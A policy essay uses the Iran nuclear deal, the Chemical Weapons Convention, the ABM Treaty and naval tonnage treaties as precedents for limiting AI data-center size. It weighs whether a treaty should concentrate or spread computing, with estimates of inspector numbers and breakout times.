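In 2015, Iran reached a nuclear agreement with the United States, China, Russia, France, Germany, Britain and the European Union. Iran kept part of its uranium enrichment equipment running at one site, put the rest in storage, and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) closely monitor its nuclear sites and the stored equipment. In return, the other parties lifted sanctions. The agreement is probably the closest precedent for a limit on AI sites, because it fixed the number and model of machines one site could run. Older treaties put similar limits on chemical plants, missile defenses and warships.

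### Centrifuges at Natanz and Fordow

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3–5%, and a bomb needs about 90%. A centrifuge raises the share slightly by spinning uranium gas, so operators join many centrifuges with pipes into a cascade. EEAS's *Annex I*, the nuclear part of the agreement as the EU's diplomatic service publishes it, contains these limits:

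| What the agreement limited | Limit | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment at Natanz | 5,060 centrifuges of the oldest type (IR-1), in at most 30 cascades | 10 years |
| Enrichment at Fordow, an underground site | None, and no nuclear material | 15 years |
| Enrichment anywhere else | None | 15 years |
| Level of enrichment | 3.67% | 15 years |
| Stock of enriched uranium | 300 kg of uranium gas, or the equivalent | 15 years |
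| Research reactor at Arak | 20 MW of heat | None stated |

Limiting the number of centrifuges would have achieved little without also limiting their type, because newer models do several times as much work. For ten years, Iran could test only four newer types with uranium, singly or in small groups. It could design others on a computer but needed approval from a commission of the parties before building a prototype. An equivalent AI rule would limit both the number of accelerators and which models could be used.

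Iran stored its surplus centrifuges in a hall at Natanz under continuous IAEA monitoring. It also had to remove pipes, valves and power equipment, so it could not restart the cascades just by switching them on. It could take a machine out of storage only to replace a broken one, after the IAEA had confirmed the failure.

The agreement also limited the Arak reactor's power, much as a limit in megawatts would restrict an AI site. A reactor's plutonium output depends on its power and running time. The planned design would have left about 850 grams of plutonium-239 in the fuel after 250 days, which implies roughly 1.1 kg of plutonium in total. The IAEA counts 8 kg as enough for a bomb, so Iran would have needed seven or eight 250-day cycles, and it had agreed to ship the spent fuel abroad.

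Inspectors could ask to enter Natanz and Fordow every day. They could track uranium ore for 25 years, and the main moving parts of centrifuges and the machine tools that make them for 20 years. A secret enrichment plant would therefore have needed its own secret supplies.

If inspectors suspected an undeclared location, Iran had 14 days to agree on access or another solution. The commission then had seven days to decide, by a vote of five of its eight members if necessary. Iran had three more days to comply, for a total of 24 days.

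### How the limits lengthened the time to a bomb

American officials estimated that Iran would have needed two to three months to produce a bomb's worth of uranium before the agreement and about a year under it. A rough calculation gives a similar result for the second figure and shows what each limit contributed:

- The IAEA's measure of a bomb's worth is 25 kg of uranium-235, or about 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90%.
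- Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units. An IR-1 does roughly 0.9 units a year, so 5,060 of them do about 4,550.
- Starting from natural uranium, a bomb's worth takes about 5,400 units. Starting from uranium at 3.67%, it takes about 1,460, because most of the work is already done, but it uses up around 1,240 kg of the gas.
- The permitted 300 kg covers about a quarter of a bomb's worth. Producing the rest from natural uranium brings the total to about 4,400 units, or nearly 12 months of work.

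Before the agreement, Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges and several times the 1,240 kg of gas it would have needed for a bomb. The table shows how long it would take to produce enough enriched uranium for one bomb under each limit alone and under both.

| Uranium stock | About 19,000 centrifuges | 5,060 centrifuges |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 1 month | 4 months |
| 300 kg | 3 months | 12 months |

Iran would have been four months from a bomb's worth of material under the centrifuge limit alone, and three months under the stock limit alone. The upper left figure is lower than the official estimate partly because only about half the old machines were running. The calculation also leaves out the time Iran would have needed to rearrange its cascades.

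The agreement also let Iran keep 1,044 centrifuges at Fordow, but only if they stood idle or did work other than enriching uranium. If they had enriched uranium alongside those at Natanz, Iran would have needed less than ten months, rather than 12, to produce enough for a weapon.

### What happened to the agreement

Iran kept to the agreement at first. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the IAEA verified that Iran had, among other steps, removed more than 13,000 centrifuges and 98% of its uranium stock and stopped enrichment at Fordow.

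President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018 and restored sanctions. Iran kept to the deal's limits for about another year, then exceeded the limits on its uranium stockpile and enrichment level in July 2019 and resumed enrichment at Fordow that November. By April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%. It also reduced inspectors' access and in 2022 removed monitoring cameras.

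The agreement's limits would have loosened anyway. From the eighth year, Iran could begin making two advanced types of centrifuge, at first without their rotors. The Bipartisan Policy Center warned that this would give Iran a "surge capacity" as soon as the first restrictions ended. The limit of 5,060 centrifuges would have expired in January 2026.

On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its separate, permanent duty to account for nuclear material. A later IAEA report, reproduced on the Iranian news site Tabnak, describes what followed. Israel attacked Iran on June 13, the United States struck three nuclear sites on June 22, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month. A new inspection arrangement, signed in Cairo in September, gave inspectors access to undamaged facilities. But the United Nations restored its sanctions later that month, according to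 Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile of near-weapons grade*, and Iran ended the arrangement in November.

Inspectors then had to rely on satellite images. The Los Angeles Times article *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026) reports that commercial images showed regular traffic at a tunnel entrance in Isfahan and activity at Natanz and Fordow. Without access, the IAEA could not confirm what the activity was for.

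War broke out again on February 28, 2026, and in September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council. In a report circulated on November 13, the agency put the missing uranium at 440.9 kg of highly enriched and 8,599.6 kg of lower-enriched material, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Inspectors had visited Iranian facilities almost daily before June 2025. The IAEA doesn't know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*.

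Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium is now a bigger concern than its number of known centrifuges. Enriching enough of it for one bomb from 60% to 90% would take less than 2% of the work Iran would have needed under the agreement, so a small hidden plant might be able to do it. The IAEA's director, Rafael Grossi, has said the whole stock could yield up to ten bombs, but that this doesn't mean Iran has one.

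The agreement's limits worked as long as Iran observed them. The United States left first, so the agreement's collapse is poor evidence against limiting sites. But it does show how quickly outsiders lose track of a country's stock once inspections stop.

### One small plant for the most dangerous chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons in its 193 member states. Its Schedule 1 lists the most dangerous chemicals, such as sarin and mustard gas, which have few peaceful uses. States may still make small amounts for research, medicine and protection, for instance to test gas masks. Federation of American Scientists' *Annex on Implementation and Verification* reproduces the rules, which set limits for each kind of facility:

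| Facility | Limit | Declaration and inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Single small-scale facility, one per state | 100 liters per reaction vessel and 500 liters in total | Yes |
| One other facility for protective purposes | 10 kg a year | Yes |
| Other research, medical or pharmaceutical facilities | 10 kg a year each | Yes |
| Research, medical or pharmaceutical laboratories | Less than 100 grams a year each | No |

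The 500-liter total excludes vessels of 5 liters or less. Separately, the country as a whole may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals at any time and acquire no more than one tonne in a year.

The vessel limit restricts how much the plant can make at once, much as a limit in FLOP/s restricts a computing site, but it doesn't restrict the yearly total. If a fifth of each filling became product, for example, 500 liters would yield about 100 kg, and ten fillings would reach one tonne. The plant's production lines must not be set up for continuous operation, which slows it further, but the one-tonne limit sets the yearly maximum.

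The exemption for small laboratories is similar to the MIRI draft's exemption for clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents, but narrower. It doesn't cover work for protective purposes, which often involves the military, and the chemicals these laboratories hold still count toward the country's one-tonne limit. The MIRI draft doesn't limit the total computing power of a country's exempt clusters.

A state must give 180 days' notice before opening its main plant or changing it. The notice for opening includes the plant's exact location, an inventory of its equipment and detailed diagrams. Inspectors check the volume of the vessels on the first visit, and afterward how much the plant produces.

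The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the inspections. It counted 28 Schedule 1 facilities in 24 states at the end of 2024 and inspected 11 of them that year, with each inspection taking an average of 21 inspector days (OPCW, 2025). One Schedule 1 facility is at Britain's military laboratory at Porton Down, which was inspected in 2023, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2023 on the operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*.

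States mostly file their required declarations. OPCW's *Status of Submission of Annual Declarations Regarding Projected Activities and Anticipated Production* (2025) shows that 21 of the 24 states met the deadline for declaring their 2026 plans. Inspectors recorded no "uncertainty" about compliance in the 200 industrial inspections in 2024, which also covered less dangerous chemicals, though 11 inspections raised issues that needed further attention.

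For chemicals with wide civilian uses, the convention relies on declarations and occasional inspections. In 2024, inspectors visited 137 of the 4,441 plants in the largest category, or 3%. At that rate, they would visit each plant once every 32 years on average.

Trade records are less reliable. In 2023, states declared 807 transfers of the less dangerous listed chemicals above the reporting threshold, and the exporting and importing states' records did not match for 567 of them. Many of the mismatches are probably clerical errors, but a register of AI chips that relied on exporters' and importers' reports could have the same problem.

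A state's declaration can be incomplete. After joining the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, Syria amended its first declaration 20 times, adding a production plant, four research facilities and work on six chemical warfare agents. At the end of 2024, 19 of the 26 issues that inspectors had raised were still open. The convention lets a state demand a "challenge inspection" anywhere in another member state, but no state requested one in 2024, and none is known to have done so in any earlier year.

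The convention has still achieved a great deal. By July 2023, its members had destroyed all their declared chemical weapons stockpiles, more than 70,000 tonnes. They had also destroyed 74 declared production plants and converted another 23 to permitted uses.

### Missile-defense sites and radars

In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to build nationwide defenses against each other's missiles. Each could defend two areas, one around its capital and one around a field of its own missiles. Each area was limited to a radius of 150 km, 100 launchers and 100 interceptor missiles, according to the treaty text at the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library. The areas had to be at least 1,300 km apart, as NTI explains, which kept them from merging into one larger defense. In 1974 the two governments cut the limit to one area each.

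A country building a missile defense could add launchers fairly quickly, but a large radar took years to build and was easy to see from above. The treaty therefore restricted radars both inside and outside the defended areas. Around the capital, radars were limited to six circular complexes, each no more than 3 km across. A missile field could have two large radars and eighteen smaller ones. The text in Russian Life (2012) requires the two large ones to be "comparable in potential" to radars that existed or were under construction when the treaty was signed.

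The two governments defined a radar's potential as its average emitted power in watts multiplied by its antenna area in square meters. Outside a few permitted uses, neither side could deploy a phased-array radar (one that steers its beam electronically) with a potential above three million. A radar could reach that limit with 10 kilowatts and a 300-square-meter antenna, or with 30 kilowatts and a 100-square-meter antenna, so designers could not avoid the limit by trading power for area.

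Each side checked the other with national technical means, mainly satellites, and a joint commission handled disputes. Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)* notes that the treaty also banned mobile, sea-based, air-based and space-based defenses, which would have been much harder to count.

In 1983, American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's edge, facing outward. This one stood about 750 km from the nearest border and faced northeast across Soviet territory. The Soviet government said it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted. It admitted the violation only in 1989 and then agreed to dismantle the radar, which had never entered service.

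Satellites therefore found the radar before it could operate, but the dispute over its purpose took six years to resolve. The main problem was that the treaty exempted space-tracking radars, which can look much like early-warning radars from above. If negotiators exempted inference sites from a limit, an owner could similarly claim that a prohibited site was for inference.

The treaty lasted 30 years, and neither country built a nationwide defense during that time. President George W. Bush gave six months' notice in December 2001, and the United States left in June 2002.

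### Tonnage per warship

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited each battleship to 35,000 tons and each cruiser to 10,000, excluding fuel and reserve water for the boilers. To save weight, the British put all the main guns of their *Nelson*-class battleships forward of the bridge so that a shorter stretch of hull needed heavy armor. Japan and Italy built some cruisers over the limit. The treaty capped each navy's total battleship tonnage but not its total cruiser tonnage, so navies built many cruisers of close to 10,000 tons. A second treaty in 1930 limited total cruiser tonnage for the largest naval powers.

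### Where AI differs

AI chips have far more civilian uses than centrifuges or nerve agents. So few businesses use highly enriched uranium or Schedule 1 chemicals that a state can confine them to one or two sites at little economic cost. AI chips are closer to ordinary industrial chemicals, for which the Chemical Weapons Convention sets no size limits. But only about 30 known AI sites exceeded 100 MW in June 2026, close to the number of Schedule 1 facilities that the OPCW oversees. Inspecting all of them would be manageable, but inspecting every site above 16 H100-equivalents would require a much larger inspectorate.

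AI hardware and methods also improve much faster. Iran's limit of 5,060 centrifuges was meant to last ten years. At the recent growth rate, a fixed number of new chips could do about 110 times as much computing after that long. Freezing the chip model, as the Iran agreement froze the centrifuge type, would solve the hardware part of the problem. But the agreement also relied on a bomb needing about as much uranium in 2040 as it did in 2015, whereas the computation needed for a given AI capability falls every year.

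Remote links between AI sites weaken the comparison further. Enrichment plants can combine their output only by moving uranium, in containers that inspectors can seal and count, whereas AI sites can combine theirs over a cable. The ABM Treaty's 1,300 km separation worked because an interceptor can defend only a limited area, but the same distance would not stop two AI sites from training a model together.

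Finally, computing leaves no radioactive trace, whereas uranium particles can stay in a building for years. Samples from undeclared locations in Iran gave inspectors grounds to ask about past work there. An owner of hidden accelerators could move them out and erase the records, leaving an ordinary room. A 24-day wait for access is therefore much too long for AI, since a 100 MW site could reach the MIRI draft's prohibited level of training in hours.

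AI may be easier to control in one respect, because only a few factories in the world can make the most advanced accelerators, whereas Iran could make its own centrifuge parts. Monitoring those factories would be like monitoring the machine tools that make centrifuge rotors, but it would not cover chips already sold.

### Pairing a site limit with a total

Every limit on a single site or ship in these agreements came with a limit on the total, except the cruiser rule. That rule failed, and a site limit with no national total would probably fail in the same way.

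| Limit on one site or ship | Limit on the total | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5,060 centrifuges at Natanz | No enrichment elsewhere, and 300 kg of uranium | About a year from a bomb's worth while Iran complied |
| 500 liters of vessels | One such plant and one tonne per state | Few problems at declared plants, but undeclared ones in Syria |
| 100 launchers per area | Two areas per side, later one | No nationwide defense for 30 years |
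| 35,000 tons per battleship | Total battleship tonnage per navy | Smaller battleship fleets |
| 10,000 tons per cruiser | None until 1930 | A race to build cruisers near the limit |

The limit at Natanz was in effect a national limit, because Iran could not enrich uranium anywhere else. A 100 MW limit on AI sites with no national total would work more like the cruiser rule, because a developer could build and link as many 100 MW sites as it could afford. A treaty should therefore also cap the total H100-equivalents in each country, including those in small exempt clusters.

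Finished AI models are a second counterpart to the uranium stock. Enriched uranium stores work that centrifuges have already done, and a model's parameters store computation in much the same way. Either one lets a small hidden facility start with most of the work already done. Iran could ship its surplus uranium abroad, but nobody can take back a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so a limit on finished models would have to apply before release.

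Sealed storage would work well for AI chips. If an agreement forced an owner to shrink a site, inspectors could lock the surplus chips in a monitored hall and release one only to replace a chip confirmed to have failed. Iran also had to remove the pipes that joined its centrifuges, and the AI equivalent would be removing the switches and cables between racks and storing them at another location. The longer it takes to reassemble a site, the more warning other governments have if a state decides to leave the agreement.

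Owners would also need some assurance that inspection won't make their sites targets. Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes, and The Business Times notes that military action has twice followed IAEA findings since mid-2025. Whether or not the accusation is fair, a government deciding whether to declare its largest AI sites would know that Natanz and Fordow were struck.

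## Should a treaty spread computing over small sites or gather it in a few watched ones?

A low limit on the size of a site spreads the computing of one campus over many sites, and inspectors have to watch all of them. Gathering chips in a few large sites makes inspection easier, but it leaves large clusters ready for use if the agreement fails.

### Article V and the case for gathering

The MIRI draft would gather computing in monitored sites. Under Article V, large data centers would stay where they are and remain in private hands, but inspectors must be able to get in. The draft suggests that a team should be able to reach any covered cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. Clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would mostly move into larger facilities, where their owners could use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Scher and colleagues suggest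 that governments buy the chips or offer subsidized electricity to owners who cooperate. The American government could also take chips by eminent domain if it paid compensation.

An appendix to the draft sets out a timetable that starts with the largest clusters:

| Clusters above (H100-equivalents) | States register them by | Time such a cluster needs for 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
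| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years |

The deadlines closely follow the last column. If an owner began a prohibited run on the day the agreement took effect, inspectors would arrive shortly before it finished, except at a cluster of 100,000, which needs less than three hours. The timetable also conflicts with Article V, which gives states 120 days to register and consolidate every covered cluster, including the smallest.

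Scher and colleagues also see gathering chips at a few sites as a way to limit breakout, a state's attempt to build superintelligence before anyone can stop it. Other governments can watch a few sites more closely and disable them more easily. The earlier treaty version from If Anyone Builds It says more bluntly that gathering the chips would make them easier to destroy.

### The case for spreading

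A state with many small sites would have to combine them before starting a very large run, so other governments would have more warning. An attack, fire or power failure at one small site would also do less damage.

The other argument for spreading computing over small sites is that a few huge ones make it easier for one government or company to control most of a country's AI computing. Soldiers could occupy ten buildings in a day. Scher and colleagues accept that centralized infrastructure could help an authoritarian government, but they argue that unrestricted development is worse because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of superintelligence. Spreading the sites helps only if different people control them, since one company could own a thousand small sites.

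### One million H100-equivalents in 10 sites or 1,000

Suppose one country has exactly one million H100-equivalents, all in GB300 racks. It can put them in 10 sites of 100,000 or in 1,000 sites of 1,000. The comparison rests on these assumptions:

- Chips train in 8-bit arithmetic at half their full speed, as in MIRI's own estimates.
- Each site has a fast internal network but no fast links to other sites.
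- Two inspectors, one American and one Chinese, are on duty at every site day and night. Each post takes five people to fill.
- One further inspector is needed for every 50 racks.
- A state that withdraws expels the inspectors without notice and has its code and data ready.

| | 10 sites | 1,000 sites |
|---|---|---|
| Size of each site | 550 racks, 125 MW | 5 or 6 racks, 1.25 MW |
| Inspectors | 210 | 10,100 |
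| One site reaches 10²⁴ FLOP in | 2.8 hours | 12 days |
| One site reaches 10²⁶ FLOP in | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| Share of computing lost with one site | 10% | 0.1% |
| Output of one missed site in a year | 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

Spreading the same number of racks over small sites would require more staff, nearly all of them to guard the additional doors. Weekly visits would require far fewer people. If a visit takes two people one day and each inspector works 200 days a year, 520 inspectors could visit all 1,000 sites every week. A small site needs 12 days for 10²⁴ FLOP, so inspectors would arrive before a run ended, although they would still have to recognize it as training. If the owner had linked 100 small sites, the run would take only 2.8 hours and inspectors would arrive too late. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared nuclear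 facilities.

A state that withdrew from the treaty could start a prohibited run on the day it expelled the inspectors, whether its chips were in one large site or many small ones. The large site would need 12 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, and a state with small sites would have to combine a hundred of them to match it. Constructing a building for the chips would probably add at least four months, which *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) gives as the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far. But if low-communication training works at this scale, the state could leave the chips where they are and connect the sites in days or weeks. Most of the delay that spreading seems to offer therefore depends on the links between sites.

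A missed large site could repeat Grok 4's training six times in a year. A missed small site would take 16 years to repeat it once, though it could still do about thirty training runs a year that pass the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Matching one large site would take a hundred missed small ones, or 10% of all the small sites. Missing that many is plausible, because outsiders may be unable to find sites of about 1 MW but can hardly overlook one of 125 MW.

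### Breakout time against response time

A short breakout time matters less if other governments can respond faster. Under the draft, an accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. A large site could finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP before the acknowledgment was due. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would leave other governments about a week after the explanation, compared with about a year under the Iran agreement. A week is very little time to organize sanctions and hardly enough to agree on anything stronger.

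A notice period for withdrawal helps only if the departing state intends to honor it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* uses construction times as a guide to how long the period should be. The fastest construction time is four months, which would be at the 28th percentile of notice periods in 86 international agreements. Four months may be long enough for a country that still has to build, but not for one with ten finished sites. The MIRI draft therefore requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must hand over its covered clusters or make them permanently inoperable.

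Breakout time also shrinks as countries add chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a 36-month pause between a leader and a follower. During the pause, the visible gap between their AI systems stays the same, but both keep adding hardware, so the gap becomes a poor guide to how much time the leader has to respond. In the example above, doubling the chips at each large site would cut breakout time from 12 days to six. The MIRI draft lets its Executive Council limit annual chip production for this reason.

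The paper's result depends on what counts as winning. In its main scenario, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader still reaches the target level of AI first, in month 39.6.

Destroying chips would gain far more time than moving them. Scher and colleagues estimate that a state might need a decade or more to rebuild if the world decommissioned both its AI chips and the factories that make them. They rejected this option because it would also end the safe use of existing models.

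### Data centers as military targets

On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates. A third, in Bahrain, was also damaged. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon said a drone had landed nearby, while RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* attributes the damage to debris from a nearby strike. Iranian state media claimed that Iran deliberately targeted the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence operations. An analysis from Georgia Tech describes the attacks as the first deliberate targeting of commercial data centers in wartime.

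Kahn (2026) reports that the strikes forced the sites offline and disrupted banking and payments. According to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), the fire suppression systems caused further water damage. The sites were ordinary cloud facilities, not ones for training leading models, but the strikes show that spreading computing over a few sites in the same war zone gives limited protection. Iran later threatened other American technology companies in the Gulf, including Microsoft, Google and Oracle, according to the Asia Society.

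Brookings notes that an attacker can take a large cluster offline by disabling its cooling, transformers or generators. Owners can build underground, jam drones or buy air defenses, but these measures are expensive and may not stop a long campaign of cheap drones or protect the power supply. Intelligence services have long targeted data infrastructure abroad, but Brookings considers AI data centers distinctive because they concentrate so much value in a single facility and losing access to one could quickly put a country at a strategic disadvantage. A treaty that gathered computing in a few sites would increase that concentration.

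Inspectors and attackers can both find a large site more easily because of its size and power use, as Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* points out. A small site is safer from attack partly because it is harder to find, which also makes it harder for inspectors to verify.

### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

Some strategists see this vulnerability as useful. Under "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), a proposal modeled on nuclear deterrence, states would threaten to sabotage any rival project that aimed at superintelligence. They would start with covert sabotage and cyberattacks and bomb data centers only as a last resort. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) concludes that MAIM would be stable only if each side could see what the other was doing and could sabotage it. Gathering chips in a few known sites would make projects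 easier to monitor and to sabotage.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents MAIM as an alternative to a race but identifies two weaknesses. First, better algorithms, better hardware and distributed training will at some point make big data centers unnecessary for advancing AI, and the threat of sabotage would then have no clear target. Second, if projects became resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, missiles would be the only way left to stop them. A state might then have to choose between letting a rival finish and risking nuclear war.

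A treaty that relies on threats to disable data centers conflicts with the aims of national security planners. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) calls for American AI data centers that can keep running through attacks and failures. The better the United States succeeded at that, the harder it would be for China to disable those sites if Washington broke the agreement.

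The MIRI draft also relies partly on force. Article XII allows military action against AI hardware as a last resort, and the parties promise not to treat a measured strike as an act of aggression. A nuclear-armed state probably wouldn't keep that promise after a strike on its own territory. Supporters of MAIM want data centers placed far from cities to reduce casualties. Scher and colleagues don't require this, because they think a site can probably be shut down without much harm to its surroundings.

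They also mention ways to disable sites without missiles. The United States and China could install switches in each other's clusters to shut them down permanently, or place important clusters in third countries that could confiscate them. The switches would work at small sites as well as large ones, but each side would fear that hackers might trigger them. Brookings warns that a host country can use the sites as leverage, and the Gulf strikes show that it may be unable to defend them.

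### Combining the limits

A treaty could set a low size limit for clusters that nobody monitors, a much higher one for monitored sites, and a separate limit on the links between and within those sites. The MIRI draft sets only the limit for unmonitored clusters, although its technical body may restrict bandwidth.

If the treaty kept the unmonitored limit at 16 H100-equivalents and capped each monitored site at 10,000, the country in the example would have 100 sites and need about 1,100 inspectors. Each site would draw around 12.5 MW, near the smallest size that outsiders can probably find, and would take 117 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. But this cap would require removing more than 99% of the chips at Colossus 2, so a cap of 100,000 would be easier to negotiate.

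Either cap loses most of its value if a departing state can link its sites quickly. All one million H100-equivalents, working together without losses, would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 28 hours, whether they were in 10 sites or 100. If inspectors had removed the fast switches between racks and stored them abroad, and the state needed four weeks to replace them, the same run would finish 29 days after withdrawal, unless the state could train over the slower connections that remained. Removing fast links would therefore delay a breakout more than lowering the cap on each site.

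| Design | Aims it serves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A few large monitored sites | Cheap inspection, quick disabling, low costs for cloud companies | A large run could finish days after withdrawal |
| Many small sites | Surviving attacks, limiting what one site can do alone | Many inspectors, and sites that are hard to find |
| Low unmonitored limit, high monitored limit | Easier inspection, smaller loss if one site fails | A departing state can link its sites |
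| Both limits, with fast links removed | Easier inspection and slower breakout, while allowing inference | Inspectors must watch cables and switches constantly |

The last design is the best choice for a treaty that is mainly meant to prevent large training runs. Negotiators worried about attacks could use somewhat more sites and still keep most of the benefit of gathering computing in a few places. For example, forty sites of 25,000 H100-equivalents would need about 510 inspectors, and losing one site would remove 2.5% of the country's computing. Each site would draw around 31 MW, so it would still be large enough to find from outside.
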